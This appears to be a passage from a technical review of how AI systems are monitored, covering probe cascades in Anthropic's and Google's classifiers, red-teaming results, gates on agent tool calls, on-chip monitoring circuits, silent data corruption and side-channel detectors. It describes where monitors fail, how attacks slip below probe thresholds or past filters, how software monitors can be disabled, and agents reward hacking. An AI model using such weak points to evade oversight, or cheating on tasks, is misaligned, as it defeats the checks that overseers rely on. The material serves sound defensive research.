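A false positive rate of 8.7 per cent is far too high for a monitor that refuses answers, but quite normal for one that only selects cases for a closer check. Suppose the 87,853 alarms in the Goodfire example went to a text monitor that catches 95 per cent of the bad sessions it receives and flags 1 per cent of the safe ones. The text monitor would confirm 893 bad sessions and raise 869 false alarms, so about half of the final alarms would be real, and it would read only 8.8 per cent of the traffic. In such a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more. The assumed 1 per cent is probably optimistic, since sessions that a probe misclassifies may also be harder than average for a text monitor.

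Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds for the probe's score. The cascade treats a prompt as harmless if its score is at or below the lower threshold, and as an attack if its score is at or above the upper one. A language model classifies prompts with scores in between.

In the earlier table of nine requests, a single threshold of 0.5 led to two mistakes, a false alarm on C and a miss on F. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.7, the probe flags A and B, allows G, H and I, and sends C, D, E and F to the language model. If the language model classifies those four correctly, the cascade makes no mistakes. The cascade can also do better than the language model alone. For example, if the language model would have missed B, the cascade would still catch it, because the probe flags B first.

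The simplest way to choose the two thresholds is to start from a single one and send the language model every prompt whose score lies within a fixed distance of it. Kramár and colleagues found this too restrictive, because the best range may not be centered on that threshold when one kind of error is worse than the other, so they tried many pairs of thresholds and compared the weighted error and cost of each. A service can also get a cost between those of two pairs by randomly choosing which one to apply to each prompt.

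With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade consulted it on about 8 per cent of cases and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The paper also reports that a cascade that beats Flash costs roughly one fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. If the prompts sent to Flash were of average length, consulting it on 8 per cent of cases would cost about one twelfth as much as consulting it on all of them. A cost of one fiftieth therefore implies either a narrower band or much shorter prompts than average going to Flash, which is possible in a test that includes prompts of 900,000 tokens.

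Sending more prompts to Flash beyond the best point made the results worse, so the probe must have classified some prompts with extreme scores better than Flash did, at least under this error measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small Flash Lite also did better in a cascade with the probe than alone. Combining the probe with Flash gave better results than combining it with Pro at every cost, even though the researchers favoured Pro by leaving out the cost of the text it generates while reasoning.

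The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. Kramár and colleagues also drew the cost curves by varying the thresholds on the test data. They don't consider this a problem because only one quantity varies, but the lowest point on such a curve will tend to look slightly better than it would on new data. The evidence that a cascade can match Flash for much less money is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate than Flash.

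McKenzie and colleagues tested a related design that sends a fixed percentage of cases to a language model, choosing those on which the probe is least certain. They measure uncertainty by where a score ranks among the others, so a score of 0.75 need not mean a 75 per cent chance. The probe can have many false positives as long as most fall in the uncertain region, where the language model can correct them. Fixing the percentage also makes the cost of running the language model predictable. But if doubtful requests suddenly become more common, some will exceed the quota and won't reach the language model.

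In any of these cascades, a harmful request that the probe scores below the lower threshold never reaches the language model. That threshold therefore limits how many attacks the whole system can catch, however good the language model is.

### Anthropic's production system

The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a probe on that model's activations to score every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text monitor, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task, which reads the prompt and the answer together. The final score is

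z = 0.55 × (probe's raw score) + 0.45 × (text monitor's raw score)

and the system refuses if z is too high.

Suppose the refusal threshold is 0. If the probe gives +3 and the text monitor gives -4, the final score is 0.55 × 3 - 0.45 × 4 = -0.15, and the answer continues. If the probe gives +5 and the text monitor still gives -4, the final score is 0.95, and the system refuses. The probe therefore still strongly influences the decision after the text monitor has scored the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues include both scores because, in their tests, the combination stopped more attacks than either monitor alone, and equal weights were close to the best.

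Unlike the probe in the Gemini cascade, Anthropic's probe has no upper threshold above which its score alone triggers a refusal. One reason for caution is that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text monitors did.

The researchers ran the system as a shadow deployment on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring real exchanges without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99 per cent of those exchanges. The system would have refused the rest, 0.05 per cent of all traffic.

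Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post summarising the work, calls the 0.05 per cent a refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any real attacks. The difference is small if attacks are very rare, but the published figures do not show how many of the 500 refusals per million queries would have been justified. If 1 query in 10,000 were an attack, at most 100 of those refusals could be justified.

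The table compares the final system with three earlier ones that the researchers built or rebuilt. The previous generation, in the first row, used separate text monitors for prompts and answers. The second system used one text monitor for the whole exchange, and the third put a smaller text monitor in front of that one. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

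| System | Computing overhead (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text monitors | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| One text monitor for the exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small text monitor, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and text monitor | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

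#### Cost

Most of the saving from using a probe is easy to reconstruct. Let the cost of running the larger text monitor on all traffic be 1. In the third system, a text monitor about a third of that size read everything and passed on about 10 per cent:

1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43

The small text monitor therefore accounted for 77 per cent of the cost. Replacing it with a probe, whose cost is close to zero, and escalating 5.5 per cent of traffic cuts the total from 0.43 to 0.055, about an eightfold reduction. The paper reports both the 77 per cent share and the eightfold reduction. Almost all of the final system's cost comes from escalation, so the total would double if the escalation rate rose to 11 per cent.

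Some of the savings in the table come from newer models and a more efficient pipeline rather than from cascades and probes. The cost fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third systems, but these changes made the larger text monitor three times cheaper even without a cascade.

The 3.5 per cent figure is the final system's overhead relative to that of the previous generation, not relative to the computation needed to run Claude. Anthropic's post says the system would add about 1 per cent extra computation if it were applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The post also states that the original Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and co-workers described in 2025, added 23.7 per cent. Taking 3.5 per cent of 23.7 per cent gives 0.8 per cent, which is roughly consistent with the 1 per cent figure. The same text monitor would add a larger percentage to a model smaller than Opus, because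 the smaller model itself would use less computation.

#### Refusals

How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic's post gives a reduction of 87 per cent, from the 0.38 per cent of production traffic that Sharma's group reported for the original system to 0.05 per cent for the final one. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent for their own version of the previous generation, which makes the reduction about 32 per cent. The second and third systems in the table refused less than the final one, so the move to a probe let the system use much less compute but did not lower the refusal rate.

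#### Red-teaming

Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got detailed answers to all eight questions. The rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts is the lowest of the four systems, and the previous generation's rate was 0.019.

One vulnerability is very little to base a rate on. If the final system were as easy to break as the third one, and each attempt had the same small chance of success, the testers would have found one vulnerability or none about 48 per cent of the time. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found that few about 12 per cent of the time. The results are good evidence that the system that uses less compute is not dramatically weaker than those that use more, but they do not establish that it is stronger. The comparison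 is also imperfect because the systems guarded different Claude models and the researchers changed the questions and the testers' rewards along the way.

The third system's paid testers found no attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the testing programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. It is therefore risky to rely on the programme alone.

### Which companies use probes

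*AI safety at the frontier*, a review of research papers, states in its *paper highlights of January 2026* that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe. The claim about Google goes slightly further than the paper by Kramár and colleagues, which mentions deployed probes but reports cascade results only from test sets. Anthropic's published results come from the shadow deployment, but Booth reports that the company already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

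OpenAI has used a similar cascade that does not start with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues describe its first stage as a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous topic, such as biology, and if so triggers a second check that takes more compute. Filtering by topic is easier than recognising an attack, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as those about biology homework, to the second stage. Anthropic's probe is meant to pick out suspicious exchanges within the topic.

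In OpenAI's later work with Goodfire, Goodfire's researchers will use models' internal signals to look for unexpected behaviour during training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report on the agreement. The report adds that they will report mainly to OpenAI's research teams. Researchers in that setting can spend days investigating an alarm, so the threshold can be much lower than for a monitor that interrupts customers.

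Probes also have more routine uses, such as detecting personal information. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that do this for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The probes read the output of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a longer list of mostly zeros. They performed about as well as language models used as judges, at much lower cost. Personal information is far more common in customer messages than requests for weapons, and a false alarm can do little harm. If the service masks a harmless number by mistake, the customer may still get a useful answer.

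### Rules that combine several probes

A probe trained to detect "cybercrime" gives one score for a very broad category. GAVEL, a research project its developers chose to present at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, breaks such categories into smaller parts called cognitive elements. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* gives "create content" and "personal information" as examples. A rule combines several elements into a logical statement that describes a threat such as phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money.

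The developers want people to share elements and rules openly, as security teams already do with Snort, which looks for known patterns in network traffic, and YARA, which looks for them in files. An operator could then add a rule without training a new probe, if the necessary elements exist. The operator could also see which elements caused an alarm, which a single score of 0.93 for "cybercrime" doesn't show.

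Combining elements could also help with rare harm. Suppose a phishing rule requires three elements, and the detector for each one fires in 5 per cent of harmless sessions and 90 per cent of phishing sessions. If the detectors make independent errors, the results are:

| Rule | Harmless sessions flagged (%) | Phishing sessions caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One element alone | 5 | 90 |
| All three elements | 0.0125 | 72.9 |
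| Any of the three | 14.3 | 99.9 |

Requiring all three elements cuts false alarms by a factor of 400 and loses less than a fifth of the real cases. Real elements will do worse because they also occur together in legitimate work. For example, a marketing assistant routinely creates content from customers' personal information. A rule also needs a limit on how far apart its elements can be, because all three may well appear by chance somewhere in a session of 100,000 tokens.

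SC Media's brief, based on an article in *Dark Reading*, describes activation analysis as independent of language and able to detect malicious intent even when users reword prompts to get past filters. It gives no error rates or other test results for GAVEL, so it is hard to judge how far that is true.

### Gates on an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or sending emails. The model only writes a request to use a tool, and separate software carries it out, so a monitor can conveniently intervene between the two steps. The software can wait for the probe's score before it sends an email, and it can hold a doubtful action until a text monitor or a person reviews it. The delay matters less than in a chat, where a user is watching the words appear.

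Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) proposes using probes to detect in real time when an agent is reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score on a task. Goodfire reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. A service could use such a signal to stop an agent mid-task instead of discovering the cheating afterwards.

False alarms accumulate over an agent's actions, as they do over the windows of a long text. If a gate flagged 5.5 per cent of ordinary calls, the rate given earlier for the probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, and did so independently for each call, the chance of at least one interruption in a harmless task of 50 calls would be

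1 - 0.945⁵⁰ = 0.94

A reviewer who had to approve every flagged call would see about 2,750 per 1,000 tasks. Most calls, such as those that read a public web page, are harmless. If the gate covered only the three calls in each task that send data out, delete something or spend money, the chance of interrupting a task would fall to 16 per cent, and the reviewer would see about 165 calls per 1,000 tasks. But the operator would have to decide in advance which tools can do damage, and harmful calls to any other tool would go unchecked.

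## Reading values and checking them inside the chip

Anyone who controls the program that serves a model can remove a software monitor's hook or give its probe the wrong numbers. A circuit on the chip could instead read values straight from the wires. It could run at a clock speed close to that of the arithmetic it monitors, and it could read values that software hooks never receive, such as the attention scores that fused operations discard.

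Engineers have mostly designed such circuits for other purposes: measuring performance, debugging training, detecting manipulated images and catching faulty arithmetic. Most of the circuits' measurements are much cruder than a probe's score.

### A small processor beside the tensor core

Language models spend most of their computation on matrix multiplication, which GPUs carry out in circuits called tensor cores. McDougall, Wadle and colleagues (2025), in *IPU*, propose putting a tiny programmable processor, the introspection processing unit, right beside a hardware block such as a tensor core. One of their examples is a program that keeps a histogram of the tensor core's outputs:

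1. While designing the chip, engineers choose up to 32 signals in the block and wire them to the unit.
2. Before the model runs, software on the host computer loads a signed program into the unit and sets when it should start and stop.
3. In each clock cycle, the unit reads the output values, finds the bin that each one belongs in and adds one to that bin's count. The example has 1,024 bins of equal width.
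4. Every million cycles, the unit sends the counts over the chip's internal network to the host's memory.

The unit has no way to send signals into the block, so it can't change the model's answer or make the block wait. It drops any new values that arrive while it is still processing the previous ones. A buffer would only postpone the loss, because a program slower than the incoming data falls further behind with every cycle.

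Sending summaries instead of raw values greatly reduces traffic. At 1.4 billion cycles per second, copying out one 32-bit value per cycle would take 5.6 gigabytes per second. The histogram, at four bytes per count, takes about 5.7 megabytes per second, roughly a thousandth as much.

But a histogram loses the order of the values, which a probe needs. The activation (0.8, 0.1, -0.5) had a raw score of 1.1 in the earlier hand-worked example. The same numbers in reverse order give

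2 × (-0.5) + 0 × 0.1 + (-1) × 0.8 - 1 = -2.8

and exactly the same histogram. The unit is programmable, so it could in principle compute a weighted sum. To do so, it would have to know which neuron and which user's token each value belonged to, and only the serving software keeps those records. This makes it hard for a probe in silicon to be fully independent of the software.

McDougall and colleagues did not test the tensor-core histogram. Their GPU experiment used three one-bit signals, which showed whether the tensor core and two other parts of the processor were busy in each cycle. The unit took up about 0.6 per cent of the area and used about 0.5 per cent of the power of the GPU processor it was attached to. These figures come from a circuit design and simulations, not a manufactured chip.

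### Debugging circuits on reprogrammable chips

An FPGA is a chip that developers can reconfigure after manufacture, so they can add a monitoring circuit without making a new chip. In *Flexible Instrumentation for Live On-Chip Debug of Machine Learning Training on FPGAs* (2021), Noronha, Que and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and Imperial College London designed a circuit that monitors a network while it trains.

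The circuit takes a list of N numbers from the network's hardware and compares each with M ranges at once. The next stage counts the numbers in each range. Depending on the ranges, the result can be a histogram, a count of zeros or a count of invalid values, such as infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of an operation like 0/0). Other stages can add, multiply and average. Developers can load new instructions during training to change what the circuit measures. The circuit sends results off the chip as it produces them.

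In one example, the researchers simulated a small network in software. Its accuracy fell sharply after 33 passes through the training data and recovered after 44. When the accuracy fell, almost every ReLU neuron in the ninth layer was stuck at zero, and counting the zeros would have revealed this cause. The count had been rising for some time before the drop, so no single batch of data caused it.

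Checking more ranges at once makes the circuit faster but much larger. The table shows the results for lists of 128 numbers on a large Intel FPGA. The last column follows from the number of ranges the circuit can check in one cycle.

| Ranges checked at once | Share of chip (%) | Highest clock speed (MHz) | Cycles for a 128-bin histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 36.7 | 129 | 1 |
| 32 | 12.2 | 129 | 4 |
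| 8 | 6.1 | 165 | 16 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 168 | 128 |

An earlier circuit with fixed measurements took up 11.4 per cent of the chip and could run at 200 MHz. If the monitoring circuit shares a clock with the network's hardware, its lower speed limit could slow training. The smaller versions have to skip most of the data or accept long delays. These limits are acceptable for debugging, since a layer of dead neurons stays dead for many thousands of cycles, but a safety monitor might miss a short harmful passage.

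### Tracing the neurons behind a decision

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) describes hardware designed to detect adversarial images, which have been slightly altered to fool a network. Like the method based on on/off patterns described earlier, it compares an image's activations with a record for the predicted class. But it records only the neurons that contributed most to the decision, and it can trace them through every layer.

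The toy network from the beginning shows how the tracing works. Its input was (3, 1), its middle layer gave (2, 0) and its output was 1. Suppose the method selects the fewest neurons that account for at least half of each value. The first middle neuron contributed 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the output and the second contributed nothing, so only the first is important. That neuron's own value of 2 came from contributions of 3 and -1, so the first input alone accounts for at least half of it. The path runs from the first input through the first middle neuron to the output.

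The developer traces the paths of correctly classified training images and combines them into one path per class, which includes every neuron that was important for any of the images. At run time, the hardware traces the new image's path and measures how much it overlaps with the path of the predicted class. A small classifier then decides from the overlap whether the image is adversarial. Different classes have quite different paths, with an average similarity of 36 per cent between two classes in AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier.

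Tracing backwards from the answer is slow, because it can start only after the network has finished and it has to rank many contributions. Gan and colleagues therefore tried replacing the ranking with a fixed threshold. They also tried tracing forwards by picking the largest values in each layer, which the hardware can do while the network computes the next layer. The table shows the total time relative to running the network alone.

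| Method | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards, ranked contributions | 12.3 | 195.4 |
| Ranking in half the network, threshold in the rest | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Backwards, fixed threshold | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Forwards, fixed threshold | 1.02 | 2.1 |

The paper's figure of 2 per cent extra time applies only to the fastest method on AlexNet. On ResNet18, which has 18 layers, the same method doubled the time. The slowest method had an AUROC of 0.94 on AlexNet, averaged over five kinds of attack. The fastest was less accurate and scored 0.03 below an earlier detector called EP. Tracing backwards with ranking through only AlexNet's last three layers was a better compromise. It took 1.1 times as long as running the network alone and was almost as accurate as tracing all eight layers. The extra circuits increased the chip's area by 5.2 per cent, again according to a design and simulations.

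Gan and colleagues also attacked their own detector by altering images until the activations resembled those of a real image from another class. Detection became less accurate as the attack matched more layers, though the researchers still consider the detector effective. The attack matched the neurons' values rather than the path itself, because the usual optimization methods can't handle ranking and thresholds. The researchers leave open whether a better search could find images that match the path too.

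DNNGuard, also from 2020, detects adversarial images with a separate classifier, an approach that *HASI* (2021) describes as having high overhead. HASI instead adds noise while the network runs and uses the effect on the output to tell adversarial images from normal ones. In *DNNShield*, Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) randomly leave out parts of the network and compare the output with that of the full network. They found that earlier defences of this kind were too weak against attacks that make the network very confident in a wrong answer, so their design adjusts its response according to the network's confidence. It detected 86 per cent of adversarial images on one network and 88 per cent on another. Detection rates depend on the threshold, so these figures can't be compared directly with Ptolemy's AUROC. The published tests of Ptolemy and DNNShield are all on image classifiers.

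### Range checks for faulty arithmetic

A chip can also make mistakes without any attacker. In silent data corruption, a hardware fault produces a wrong number and nothing signals an error. Such faults are rare on a single chip, but large training runs use thousands of chips. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini team estimated that silent corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks.

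The simplest check, like the boxes described earlier, flags any value outside a recorded range. This works well for some errors because of how computers store numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number E, and 23 fraction bits that form a whole number f. For ordinary numbers, the value is

(-1)ˢ × (1 + f / 2²³) × 2^(E - 127)

For 0.5, s and f are 0 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, so the value becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Any sensible range check would catch this. Other flips are much harder to notice:

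| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result | Outside a range of -100 to 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | yes |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | no |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | no |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 | no |
| Sign bit | -0.5 | no |

Only the first of the 32 possible single-bit flips moves the value out of range. Catching it is still useful, because it could disable a probe. If an activation entry that the probe weights by -1 jumped to 1.7 × 10³⁸, the probe's score would fall to practically zero and the monitor would treat the text as harmless.

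*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA-led study, simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU. It used over three million hours of simulator time and produced about 600 million corrupted values. Only 1 per cent were infinity or NaN, the values that software most often checks for. Another 51 per cent were zeros, and the remaining 48 per cent were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. Most of these wrong numbers had more than one flipped bit, and their exponent bits flipped less often than their fraction bits.

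A range check could therefore have caught at most about half of the corrupted values, since nearly every range includes zero. It might catch a larger share of faults, because one fault often corrupts many values. Faults in the GPU's control circuits often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of one processor's output, mostly with zeros. A circuit that counts zeros, like the FPGA one, could detect this. But the simulation may overstate how common zeros are, because the output memory started at zero and some faults stopped the GPU from writing to it. In a serving engine that reuses memory, the same faults could leave old values there instead.

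### Checksums for matrix multiplication

A checksum can catch a wrong number even when it looks ordinary. It uses a property of matrix multiplication. Let C = AB. The entry in row i and column j of C is

cᵢⱼ = Σₗ aᵢₗ bₗⱼ

Adding up column j and changing the order of the sums gives

Σᵢ cᵢⱼ = Σᵢ Σₗ aᵢₗ bₗⱼ = Σₗ (Σᵢ aᵢₗ) bₗⱼ

The sum in the last brackets is the total of column l of A. So the column sums of AB equal the column sums of A, multiplied by B. The chip can compute the column sums of AB both ways and compare the results.

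Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its column sums are 62 and 72. The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and multiplying them by B gives

4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

If a fault turns 43 into 47, the first column adds up to 66 instead of 62. Rows can be checked the same way, because the row sums of AB equal A times the row sums of B. Here the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93. The error must be 4, located where the first column meets the second row, so the chip can subtract 4 and continue. This is called algorithm-based fault tolerance, and Xia and colleagues credit it to a 1984 paper by Huang and Abraham.

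The column check needs very little arithmetic. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations and the check takes about 4n², so it adds a fraction 2/n of the work, or 0.05 per cent for n = 4,096. The slowdown in practice can be far larger. Xia and colleagues tested ATTNChecker, which uses checksums to protect attention during training, and measured a slowdown of 7.65 per cent on a model with 1 billion parameters and 36.7 per cent on one with 0.6 billion. This is probably because the check has to read the data again and small models have small matrices.

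Errors of +4 and -4 in the same column would cancel out in its sum. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can also give a slightly different total. The check has to tolerate these small differences, so it misses small errors. It also covers only the multiplication. If A was already wrong, both calculations use the wrong A and their results match.

For the same reason, a checksum gives no information about whether the output is harmful. The identity holds for any A and B, so when the hardware works properly, every checksum matches, even if a model writes instructions for a nerve agent or misclassifies an adversarial image. Checksums test only whether the hardware did the arithmetic correctly, while probes and path tracing are used to detect something unusual or dangerous in what the network computed.

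### Silent corruption in language models

Recent work on silent corruption in language models mostly concerns training, where a wrong number can end up in the weights and affect every later answer. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that the loss can stay about the same while the weights drift away from those of a healthy run, so researchers who watch only the loss can miss the damage.

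Xia and colleagues flipped bits in two small language models during training to find out which errors do lasting damage. Errors in queries and keys, the vectors attention uses to calculate its scores, hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in other parts, such as the MLP, caused bigger jumps in the loss, but later training mostly corrected them.

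Their system, TrainSDC, therefore computes queries and keys twice and compares a short fingerprint of each result. For the other parts, it monitors how much the residual stream grows or shrinks when a block adds its output:

g = ln(size after) - ln(size before)

The size is the square root of the average squared entry. In this kind of training, several GPUs run the same weights on different data, so the system can compare each GPU's g with the median of the others. If one GPU's g is far from that median, all the GPUs repeat the step.

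The third part of TrainSDC limits the damage from bit flips instead of monitoring for them. It multiplies the gradients, which determine how the weights change, by 2¹⁵ and divides them by the same factor before the update. Larger numbers already have more of their high exponent bits set to 1, so a flip is more likely to shrink the number than to make it enormous.

The table gives results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a smaller rise is better. The "update check" flags suspicious changes to the weights and repeats the training step. It follows a method from *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026).

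| Protection | Slowdown (%) | Rise in perplexity, 10 wrong values per fault | Rise in perplexity, 100,000 wrong values per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.04 | training failed |
| ATTNChecker | 7.65 | 4.07 | 25.4 |
| Update check | 12.1 | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ATTNChecker, which protects only attention. It is also weak evidence of how well TrainSDC detects faults. With the chosen threshold, the residual-stream monitor caught 17 of 48 small faults and 41 of 48 large ones on this model. On a Qwen model, it caught 7 of 48 small faults and 32 of 48 large ones. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. Scaling the gradients provided most of the protection against small faults, and on its own reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.04 to 0.07.

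A more serious limitation is that TrainSDC assumes faults are temporary. If a circuit has a permanent defect, it may make the same mistake both times it computes the queries and keys, and the fingerprints will match. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* attributes the corruption seen in large training runs mostly to hidden hardware defects that show up only under certain conditions. So the experiments may not cover the most common kind of fault.

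Engineers at ByteDance have worked on finding defective GPUs in production. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that GPUs that pass general stress tests often fail on particular training data. Its system, SDCHunter, therefore replays the exact work and data that led to the failure, and has dealt with 40 incidents. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026), Lei, Zheng and colleagues present a system that looks for corruption during training in two stages, a sensor and a verifier, much like a cascade of a probe and a text monitor.

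Fewer studies cover models in use. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes a tool that flips bits in individual GPU instructions while a language model is answering, so researchers can trace how the errors spread.

### What is already in use

Data-centre GPUs already have some checks built in. The GPU that Tung and colleagues modelled, which reflects one in use today, has error-correcting memory. This memory stores extra bits that let it find and repair flipped ones. But if the arithmetic circuits produce a wrong number, the memory stores that number with matching extra bits, so the check passes. In the simulations, about 28,000 faults either triggered one of the GPU's error detectors or made the program hang, while 25,000 corrupted the output silently.

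SDCHunter is software for the GPUs already in ByteDance's clusters, so it needs no new chips. The FPGA circuit is also fairly easy to adopt, because its code is public and developers can load it onto a chip they can buy. Ptolemy and the introspection unit would need new chips. McDougall and colleagues point out that the monitoring tools in existing processors can't run custom programs on internal signals, as their unit would.

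Even a chip with an introspection unit might not provide independent monitoring. Some processors, including NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, have confidential modes that switch monitoring off because internal signals could leak private data. McDougall and colleagues expect operators to disable introspection units wherever the parties don't trust each other, which is where a monitor independent of the operator would be most useful.

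## Power use, electromagnetic emissions and performance counters as indirect signals

A circuit that reads values inside a chip requires the cooperation of the chip's designer or operator, which many people who depend on a neural network can't get. A carmaker may buy a camera module whose network it can run but not inspect. The carmaker can still measure how much power the module draws, pick up the electromagnetic field around it or, on many processors, count events such as memory accesses. None of these measurements requires access to the network's weights.

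These signals are far coarser than activations. If a language model with a width of 4,096 generates 50 tokens per second, a probe on one layer receives about 200,000 numbers per second. In a GPU study described below, the manufacturer's monitoring software supplied 12 useful numbers about 33 times per second, or about 400 numbers per second, for the whole GPU.

### Why computation leaves traces

In the toy network from the beginning, the input (3, 1) gives a middle layer of (2, 0), and the input (3, 2) gives (1, 1). Some chips and programs skip multiplications by zero, so they compute the output neuron with one multiplication for the first input and two for the second. In a large network, the number of zeros varies from input to input, so the time and energy vary too.

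If the program skips a neuron, it may not need to fetch that neuron's weights. This changes the number of cache misses, which occur when the processor doesn't find data in its small, fast memory and has to wait for slower memory. The program may also take different branches. For example, ReLU code may test whether a number is negative and follow one of two paths depending on the result.

Even if the chip performs the same steps for every input, its power use varies with the numbers it processes, because digital circuits use extra power when their wires switch between 0 and 1. Changing 0000 to 0010 switches one wire, while changing 0000 to 0111 switches three. The changing currents also produce an electromagnetic field that an antenna near the chip can pick up.

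### Performance counters

A performance counter keeps a running total, so a monitor reads it before and after the network processes an input and takes the difference. If the cache-miss counter goes from 5,120,400 to 5,163,900, 43,500 misses occurred between the readings. Some of these may come from other programs, unless the monitor counts only the network's process.

In *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?*, Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2018) used the Linux tool perf. Perf can record more than 1,000 kinds of event, but usually only six to eight at once, because the processor has few physical counters. To cover more events, a developer has to run the same input several times or switch the counters between events during a run, in which case each count covers only part of the run.

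To test whether performance counter readings could reveal private images, the researchers ran two image classifiers on an Intel server processor. They compared the readings between four classes of handwritten digits, and separately between four classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. Average cache misses differed significantly between every pair of classes in each dataset. Branch counts differed significantly for only two of the six pairs of digits and one of the six pairs of photographs. With six comparisons per dataset, a difference could easily appear significant by chance, so the evidence from branches is weak.

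A significant difference between averages may still be too small to classify a single image. If both classes have n images and their counts follow bell curves of equal width, the t-value from the significance test converts to an AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(t / √n)

Under a normal approximation with about 1,000 test images per digit, the smallest difference in cache misses between two digits (t = 2.5) gives an AUROC of 0.53, and the largest (t = 40.5) gives 0.90. Cache misses therefore separate some pairs of digits well and others barely better than chance.

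*AdvHunter* (2024) uses performance counters to detect adversarial images. It relies on Gaussian mixture models, which describe data as a combination of several bell curves. It needs only the predicted class from the network. The approach is similar to learning what normal activations look like, but it uses event counts instead of activations.

### From an antenna to an alarm

Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2023), in *EMShepherd*, detect adversarial images from electromagnetic emissions. Their main test used LeNet-5, a small network that sorts pictures of clothing into ten classes, on an FPGA board. Their monitor processes one image like this:

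1. An antenna near the board picks up the field while LeNet-5 runs, and an oscilloscope records it.
2. A filter keeps frequencies near 150 MHz, the clock speed of the network's hardware. Software then cuts the recording into segments, one for each burst of computation.
3. The software turns each segment into a spectrogram, a grid that shows the signal's strength by time and frequency. This reduces a segment of 30,000 samples to about 3,500 numbers.
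4. A separate neural network for each segment guesses the class of clothing from the spectrogram.
5. The monitor joins the scores from all these guesses into one list. It passes the list to an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. There is one autoencoder for each class, trained on normal images, and the monitor chooses the one for LeNet-5's predicted class.
6. If the autoencoder reconstructs the list badly, the monitor raises an alarm.

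Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a sandal so that LeNet-5 classifies it as trousers. The emissions still partly resemble those for a sandal, so the trousers autoencoder reconstructs the scores badly. This works even though the best segment gave the right class only 70 per cent of the time and some segments did no better than chance.

Ding's group compared the monitor with four software detectors, using two standard attack methods, PGD and CW. They set every detector to flag 10 per cent of normal images. These are the average detection rates over the ten classes:

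| Detector | What it reads | PGD detected (%) | CW detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | electromagnetic emissions | 91 | 94 |
| NIC | activations | 54 | 82 |
| Kernel density | activations | 54 | 58 |
| Feature squeezing | images | 58 | 69 |
| MagNet | images | 86 | 68 |

Surprisingly, an antenna did better than two methods that read activations. The emissions can't contain more information about the image than the image and the activations do, so its advantage must come from how the detectors use their data. Detection rates also varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. The monitor detected nearly every attack aimed at trousers or shoes, but only 66 to 75 per cent of those aimed at shirts or T-shirts, which LeNet-5 itself tends to confuse.

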